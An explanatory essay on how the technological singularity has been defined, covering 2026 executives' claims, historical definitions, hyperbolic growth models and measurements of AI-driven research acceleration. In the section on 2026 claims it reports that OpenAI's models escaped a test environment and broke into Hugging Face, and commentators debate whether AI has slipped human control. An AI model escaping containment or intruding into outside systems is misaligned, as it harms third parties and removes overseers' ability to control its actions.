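# Defining the singularity by machine capability or by disruption in ordinary lives

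## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity, or just "the singularity", is a proposed break in history caused by accelerating technology. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes human intelligence and then drives further progress, including progress in AI, faster than people can follow. Mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers have used the word since the 1950s without agreeing on what the break would be. Some mean an event among machines, such as an AI designing its own successor, while others mean an upheaval in human life. The disagreement mattered little while nearly everyone placed the event decades away. In 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, and it became hard to judge their claim without first working out what they meant by it.

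### The claims of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Yet he found life "much less weird than it seems like it should be", which he explained by how quickly people get used to each advance. They marvel that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. As a mechanism for the takeoff, he pointed to researchers using AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that it differs from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help.

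In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long reply on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz assumed for the sake of argument that the takeoff had started, but disputed what the calm showed. If it had started, he wrote, this was the "calm before the storm", because the world would become strange when superintelligence was built, not when it was close. He granted that people adjust quickly to odd things but doubted that they had adjusted to these ones, and asked who the "us" was in Altman's claim that most of us are used to it. He thought that scams and productivity gains were both still low because most people had not found out what the existing systems could do. Altman had also given the assurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and Mowshowitz replied that people did those things in 1000 BCE too.

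If people are calm because they get used to the changes, daily life should keep feeling manageable as the systems improve. If they are calm because nobody has built superintelligence yet and few people use the software well, the calm should end. Altman's account predicts normal life during a singularity, so normal life cannot count against it. But life would also be normal if no singularity were under way.

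Altman went further in July 2026, when he said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reproduces the post with the date July 22, three days before the podcast, though some press accounts presented it as support for Altman.

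Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach was weaker evidence than it seemed. He said a singularity would involve AI escaping human control, and also setting its own goals and sustaining itself. The second part "didn't happen at all", he said, because humans had assigned the task and OpenAI could still shut the models down. Shivam reports that James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, took the breach as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Shivam also reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

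Others relied on quite different evidence. The payments company Stripe told its investors in August that the singularity had begun on January 1, meaning a major inflection in long-term trends, according to *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026). Stripe's evidence, reported in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), was that incorporations through its service for new companies more than doubled, sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These are large jumps, but Stripe's customers are a poor sample of the economy because 88% of the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI companies, build on its platform.

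In an October speech to an International Monetary Fund audience, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress until humans struggle to keep up. In the speech, which Clark (2026) printed in *Import AI 477*, he also said that convincing evidence of its start had arrived that year. His examples included AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems and the design of viruses from scratch. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more cautious in May, placing humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity".

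In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives making such claims had defined the word. That was fair when he wrote it, though Clark later defined it in a speech. Marcus then considered several meanings, each with its own history: technology beyond human control, the merging of people with computers, a future nobody can foresee, and a machine better than any expert. He found that none of them had been met.

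### Four sources of the word

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial article, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. Von Neumann thought that these seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them "could not continue". Ulam's sentence describes accelerating technology leading to a break in human affairs, and does not mention thinking machines.

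The statistician I. J. Good (1966) focused on what machines could do in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He never used the word "singularity". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

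Good's argument depends mostly on the step from "could design better machines" to "explosion". A machine could build a better one without starting an explosion if each further improvement were harder to find than the last by enough to cancel the gain in skill. Whether progress speeds up, holds steady or fades depends on the growth equations. Good writes as though an explosion were beyond question, but his premises alone do not establish that.

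Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece, which Danaylov (2012) quotes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He came to the subject as a storyteller, and argued that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In his 1993 essay, he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and forecast that the means of creating superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

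For Vinge, greater intelligence triggers the singularity, which gets its name because prediction fails. The trigger need not be AI, and he listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, people joined very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Clark quoted Vinge to the IMF audience, but relied on his sentences about faster progress. Advising economists on how to prepare assumes that some of their models will still work, so it implies a milder singularity than the one Vinge described.

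Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea and changed it again. Vinge had written of a point, but Kurzweil described a future period in which technological change would be so rapid, and its impact so deep, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". David Wood quotes more of the passage in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, including Kurzweil's claim that the change reaches "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029, and humans and computers to merge around 2045. As in von Neumann's account, the rate of change drives the singularity, which for Kurzweil culminates in the transformation of human life.

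According to Danaylov, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that these accounts conflict. Kurzweil extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman intelligence and uses the curve to predict dates. But if Good is right, the curve should bend sharply upwards when that intelligence arrives, and if Vinge is right, nobody can say what comes afterwards.

### Machines or human affairs

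In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) looked for what the careful accounts have in common and found three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He and his colleagues had left superintelligence unstated in their 2013 definition because they took it as implied. Without that element, a case for a singularity needs only evidence that some quantity's growth is accelerating and an argument that the acceleration leads to a discontinuity, a turning point after which the old description no longer works.

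Authors differ over which quantity accelerates. Good used intelligence, Kurzweil computations per second per dollar, and the economist Robin Hanson the rate of economic growth. They also differ over duration, from a few hours to several decades. The discontinuity separates a singularity from fast progress. Eden illustrates this with the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and the emergence of superintelligence but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones in cosmic evolution. His theory is therefore an argument against the singularity, even though it allows for everything Good's machine could do.

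Eden's definition doesn't specify where the discontinuity must occur. Good places it in machines, to which the old measures of intelligence stop applying. Von Neumann and Kurzweil place it in human affairs. Vinge's falls between the two, because a model fails only when someone holds it and the world has changed too much for it to apply. Most of the 2026 dispute comes from this difference over where the discontinuity occurs. Altman could see a takeoff in OpenAI's research, while Marcus could see none when employers were quietly rehiring staff, and neither observation refutes the other.

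Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Shivam treats it as a checkable threshold that a system either meets or does not. Altman's "larval" version suggests instead that it comes in degrees, with humans doing a shrinking share of the work. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, which occurs only if the process is strong enough that progress keeps speeding up.

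A capability threshold is a level or rate of machine performance that is said to mark the singularity, whether or not people notice. One such threshold would be an intelligence explosion, and another would be superhuman ability at every intellectual task, although the Sydney academics Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, cited in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, deny that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder" on which one could overtake the other. Felt disruption is upheaval in work, income, relations or expectations, as reported by the people living through it.

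Machines can cross a capability threshold without disrupting ordinary lives, and the reverse is also possible. A laboratory's AI might begin designing its own successors without anyone outside the building noticing. Employers might also dismiss half their clerks because of software that never improves itself, which would greatly disrupt the clerks' lives without an intelligence explosion. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, requires both capability and disruption. He said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the singularity has "got to be good at everything and change everything". His standard excludes every claim made in 2026, but it doesn't settle how to classify a world that meets only half of it.

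### Five tests for a definition

No one has the authority to settle what "singularity" means, so it is more useful to ask what a definition is good for than which one is correct. Five questions help answer that.

1. Can the event be dated? Stripe named a day. Altman said that there had been no single tipping point, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'*. Seth expects people to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He and Altman even use the same picture, an exponential curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind from wherever one stands. For Altman it explains why a singularity feels smooth. Seth draws the more careful lesson, that a view available from every point on the curve is no evidence of having reached a special one.

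2. Do observers agree on it? Barrat and Jackson drew opposite conclusions from one break-in, and Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that it showed only incompetent network security. Better facts might settle some of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a deeper obstacle in his comparison with falling into a black hole, which The Week reports: the traveller crosses the point of no return and "everything still seems the same as before". People inside and outside a fast process may honestly give different reports.

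3. Does it come early enough to act on? Wood thinks that once superintelligence has emerged, matters will be out of human hands. If so, a definition that waits for its arrival is useless as a warning, and one that works only in hindsight is worse. Earlier signs have a cost as well, because some of them will be false alarms.

4. Does it pick out what matters? Jackson cares less about whether the singularity has arrived than about whether AI systems stay aligned with human intentions. A person who has lost a career to software may care about neither. A definition can be precise and still mark an event that changes nobody's decisions.

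5. Can it be gamed? Many of the claimants have something to sell, and Stripe's letter tied the singularity to its case for remaining a private company. Numbers do not remove the problem. Shivam cites the shrinking gap between Anthropic's frontier models, from 444 days to roughly 60, as a sign of acceleration, then notes that version numbers are partly a marketing decision. A company could speed up that measure by renaming its products. Reports of felt disruption are open to a different kind of influence, since a headline announcing the singularity can itself change what people expect.

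## Growth that becomes infinite in finite time

The strictest definition of the singularity comes from mathematics, where the word means a point at which a function stops having a finite value. In technology, it would mean that some growing quantity, such as machine intelligence, becomes infinite at a particular date. Modellers call this a finite-time singularity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, calls it the "strong" singularity and uses "weak" singularity for the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. He prefers the strong version because it seems to settle disagreements about how capable a machine must be before it counts, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes any threshold someone might choose.

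### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many models of this kind start from the equation dA/dt = kA^r. A is the growing quantity, such as the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly the current level of A feeds back into its growth.

If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of growth, so A rises more slowly than an exponential. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so A follows a hyperbola that climbs towards a vertical line.

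Suppose r is 2, k is 0.1 a year and A starts at 1. The solution is A = 10/(10 − t), where t is in years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the infinitely many doublings take 10 years in total. The table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every 5 years.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
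| 8.75 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 10 | infinite | 4 |

For the first five years the two curves stay within about 6% of each other, so rough measurements from that period would not be enough to distinguish them. The date when A becomes infinite is also very sensitive to r. With the same k and starting value, it is year 10 if r is 2, year 20 if r is 1.5 and year 100 if r is 1.1, while A never becomes infinite if r is 1.

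Good inferred an explosion from machines that design better machines without addressing the question of r. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes how recent modellers answer it using an equation from growth economics. In their version, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much more research a larger AI workforce produces, allowing for duplicated effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Growth is hyperbolic only if λ is larger than β.

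### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With this equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the modellers' habit of raising A to a power. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. Growing by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

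t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

A diverges at t* if the integral is finite, but does not diverge in finite time if the integral is infinite. In the worked example, the integral is 10 years.

Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as a double exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is always finite. Ord thinks such growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers gain a little from one another's work. He notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation, partly because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

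Only a narrow family of functions behaves like this, and Ord concedes that they would be little more than a curiosity if AI improved continuously. But AI improves in rounds, because a better system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are.

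A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite period. The generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year in all. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less. They can even shrink from round to round, as long as they add up to infinity. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the singularity arrives after four years.

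If each doubling in the worked example is one round, and no round can take less than six months, A still reaches 16 after about 9.4 years. From then on it doubles every six months, and in year 10 it is 32.

Ord thinks a minimum of some kind is very likely. AI systems can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fast loops would probably run out of improvements while the slow ones caught up. He finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at human speed, become faster than exponential for a while, then settle into an exponential at machine speed and finally level off.

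His argument is convincing about infinity but, as he acknowledges, has much less bearing on danger. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A definition that requires growth to become infinite would not count this as a singularity.

Even a series of good measurements could not show that a singularity is coming. If a measure of AI, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual equation would suggest a hyperbola. Ord points out that growth rates can keep rising in steps like these forever without A becoming infinite. Whether A diverges depends on the whole future path of f(A) or of the generation time, and measurements cover only the past.

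### The doomsday equation

World population has given the definition its longest test. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, started from the usual view that crowding slows the growth of a population. They suggested that people might be an exception because they can communicate and form coalitions. More people would then mean better protection against nature, better living conditions and faster growth per person. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

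N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent corresponds to an r of about 2, as in the worked example. The curve fitted the estimates with a typical error of 7%, and it diverges at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was never a serious claim.

The formula gives 2.79 billion people for 1960, close to the actual figure of about 3 billion, which Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024) takes from the statistics site Worldometer. It gives 26.6 billion for 2020, when the actual population was under 8 billion, and 46.9 billion for 2023, when the World Bank's count was 8.06 billion.

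According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the forecast was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind the curve only around 1993. But the cause of the growth had weakened some thirty years earlier. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the boom came from medicine, hygiene and food production, which kept more children alive, and not from parents choosing to have more. As survival improved, families had fewer children, a change helped by contraception and the move to cities. The boom peaked in the early 1960s, about when the paper appeared.

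The formula also shows why the fit had to fail. It requires population to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. No human population could keep up with that, because children take years to grow up and have children of their own. Ord took the term "generation time" from fields including population growth, and in this case that time could not shrink.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes the date as the point where his equation stopped giving a physically possible answer, and the paper as a warning about a trend that could not last. The paper proposed holding the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half. The rate has since fallen to slightly below half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK notes, but people also live longer now and the population is still rising. The United Nations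 expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

The hyperbola also appears in modern population estimates. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, within four years of the date predicted in 1960. After 2000, the points rise above that line.

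But Yakovenko also found that the hyperbola holds for only those three centuries. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, which would have become infinite in 3130. This undercuts the 1960 paper's claim that Elizabeth I could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On the modern estimates, the data of her time would have led her to a date more than a thousand years too late. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve.

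His own forecast calls for similar caution. He replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion in 2062. The formula he chose always puts the peak at the date when the hyperbola would have become infinite, so the timing depends heavily on that choice. He argues that a later date would not fit the figures since 2000, but he tests this only with the same formula. He allows that the decline could come a decade or two later than he forecasts, which is still well before the United Nations expects it.

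### Hyperbolas in AI data

The record for AI is much shorter. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures task length by how long a human expert takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses the human time for each task to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures.

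After METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a contributor to an internet forum fitted hyperbolas to the time horizons and reported that they fit far better than an exponential. The date of the singularity depended on how steep a hyperbola he chose. The three he considered most realistic reached infinity in November 2025, in May 2026 and on 15 November 2026, which is two days after von Foerster's doomsday date.

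Another contributor read the code and found that the first had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then compared the errors on the horizons. Fitting logarithms gives more weight to the small early values, so the exponential was bound to miss the large recent ones by more. When the second contributor fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential had about half the error of the middle hyperbola. It also fitted better when he used the logarithms for both. The first contributor accepted the correction. But the second warned against trusting the exponential very far, because a double exponential and an S-shaped curve that levels off fitted about as well.

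The most careful later comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried eight curves, including a hyperbola, on the logarithm of the time horizon and on three other measures. It fitted each curve to earlier models and scored it on how well it predicted later ones. On the time horizon and two of the other measures, two straight lines did best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential, so for the time horizon this means a switch from one exponential to a faster one. A single smooth curve through both periods would bend upwards and could easily be mistaken for the start of a hyperbola. Epoch adds that several other accelerating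 curves also did well, so the data are not enough to determine the growth rate.

Other analyses have also found that the data fit several kinds of curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's original results and finds a plateau plausible. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves, ranging from accelerating to levelling off, and concludes that the choice among them depends mostly on the analyst's prior beliefs.

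The horizons are estimates, and they have become less stable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates depend more on analysis choices as models come close to completing all of METR's tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, which changes the curvature that a hyperbola has to fit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tests a simpler assumption, that success falls off equally steeply with task length for every model. A method using this assumption was more accurate than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. METR's longest tasks also take humans only 16 hours, so the data end before the competing curves have separated much.

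Even if the time horizon did become infinite, that would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, mostly routine professional work on a computer. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work. Ord compares the horizon with the average time a machine runs before it fails, which goes to infinity when the machine stops making mistakes, while its reliability simply rises to 100%.

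The horizon can reach infinity even sooner if it is defined differently. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's own over the same period. When a reader objected in the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* that growth should stay exponential until the last few doublings, the author answered with theoretical and statistical arguments. But a singularity is almost built into this measure. The horizon is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one, and that point moves towards infinity as the curves become closer to parallel. A model could reach an infinite horizon if its reliability fell no faster than people's as tasks got longer.

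### Choosing a finite level

Kendiukhov argued that the strong singularity would satisfy everyone, since an infinite quantity has passed every level. That is true only of A, the quantity in the equation. If A is computing efficiency or a time horizon, it can become infinite while the system remains worse than people at something A doesn't measure. People who disagree about what intelligence is will also disagree about which A to use.

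No modeller seems to expect a real infinity, so someone has to choose a finite level of A at which to declare the singularity. Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field expects the growth to become truly infinite. Kendiukhov calls the infinity an approximation that marks a change of regime, and says that physical limits would stop the growth.

If growth stayed hyperbolic to the end, the choice of definition would hardly matter. In the worked example, A passes 100 about five weeks before year 10 and 1 million about five minutes before it. With exponential growth that doubles A every five years, it reaches the same levels in years 33 and 100. The two dates are also close in Kendiukhov's illustration. He measures AI by processor speed and assumes that humans start out a hundred times ahead and that AI takes over its own design once it catches up. The weak singularity then comes after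 about 10 years and the strong one about 2 years later, so a forecaster could use either and be nearly right.

The advantage disappears if growth stops being hyperbolic before the end, as population growth did. If each doubling takes at least six months, A passes 100 just before year 11 but does not reach 1 million until year 17. Two people who accept the same model and data can then date the singularity more than six years apart because they disagree about how much capability is enough.

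## Capability thresholds: superhuman ability and self-improvement

Anyone who sets a finite threshold has to decide what to measure. In 2026 people measured four things, often without separating them, even though AI can cross a threshold on one without crossing it on the others. The four were level (how well machines perform compared with people), participation (how much AI research AI does), rate (how much faster AI improves as a result), and strength (whether the improvement could sustain itself without more chips or researchers).

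### Level: machines that outdo people

A machine crosses a level threshold when it outperforms people. To check whether it has, an observer needs to know which tasks count, which people it must beat, what help it may use and how often it must succeed.

The best-known versions leave most of this open. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level. No unit measures the intelligence of mice, people and machines on one scale, so no observer could tell when a machine had reached either level.

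The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses levels that are easier to check. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the group's "superhuman AI researcher" could do all of an AI company's coding and would match its best people at judging which research ideas to pursue. A "top-expert-dominating AI" would equal or beat the best human experts at almost every cognitive task.

Even on a fixed set of tasks with a known human score, whether a model matches people can depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with standard software and at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one is a better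 guide to what Astra can do with suitable tools. Someone who sets the threshold at human performance could therefore say that Astra had practically reached it or had fallen well short. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had general intelligence.

A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. METR usually uses 50%, and raising it to 80% shortens the horizon. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the horizon's doubling time is the same at both rates. Two people can therefore agree on the trend but disagree about whether a model has reached a given threshold, such as a full day's work.

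Epoch's Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests, so it depends less on any single one. Globaia reports that the best model's score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026. But Epoch set the scale by assigning one model 130 points and another 150. No score represents human ability, so the index can show that one model is ahead of another but not that either has surpassed people.

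### Participation: who does the research

A participation threshold is a share of AI research that AI carries out. A machine could be better than people at AI research without reaching this threshold, if nobody gave it the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the threshold at the top of this scale. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Altman uses the term more loosely to include a "larval" version, and in that sense the process has already begun.

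Anthropic also publishes the most detailed measure of participation. Globaia explains that the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of the work its AI model, Claude, did each month, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August.

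The same ratings can be summarized in other ways. In August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of Anthropic's research work but had fully automated none of it. It would be accurate to say either that AI took part in nearly all of the research or that people were still involved in every part.

Claude made the ratings. When Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings were not obviously worse than human ones, but the low agreement among staff suggests that the levels are hard to tell apart. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because, as Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only overall shares, not the tasks or their individual ratings.

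OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own systems were driving its research, and announces that it had built the "automated research intern" it promised the previous autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the measurements and declared the result. It did not present the intern as the end point and, according to Fortune (2026), admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

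OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading this as three additional researchers. The figure counts working time and doesn't measure how much of the work was useful.

Outside reviewers have criticized such self-assessments before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR found the report's survey of how staff used the models too small and too coarse to provide much evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so a low share of automated work does not guarantee slow progress.

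A high share would not guarantee an explosion either. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks, from strong self-improvement, where it also gets better at improving. They find that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. Systems that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and even those that rewrite their own code rely on tests that people designed. But the survey covers systems that work largely on their own. A company whose researchers use each model to build the next may get better at improving its models, with people as part of the process. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the "self" includes those people as well as the models.

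### Rate: faster because of AI

Thresholds based on the rate of AI progress usually require that models improve at least twice as fast as they did in some earlier period, that AI's own contribution account for the doubling, and that the faster pace last.

Without the condition about AI's contribution, the threshold would be too easy to meet. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The rate of progress can therefore nearly double because people have found a better way to train models.

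Companies often report how much more each employee gets done, which is easier to measure. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster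 employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so progress speeds up by less than productivity does. Estimates of how much less vary widely. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that its employees would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that this means about a 40-fold speed-up in labour, and argues that so large a gain would do much more than double progress. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress. If the 12-fold figure from the polls accurately measured the speed-up in labour, Anthropic would be well past the threshold by Redwood's guess and far below it by Anthropic's estimate.

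Measuring the models directly avoids this conversion. Anthropic published a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but did not find a twofold acceleration. The estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

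METR then published an independent assessment on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff from mid-August to late October. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released. Scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

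METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. For a total speed-up of 2, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one if the causes add up, or 1.7 times if they multiply. The AI Futures Project uses 1.7. Both figures are slightly below the threshold, but METR's range is wide enough that the true value could be on either side. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading of the report, Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

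The finding deserves some weight, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but it depends on several choices. Including other companies' models lowers the trend from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was merely catching up with its rivals, but too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests. The index also covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow, so the ratio could be too high.

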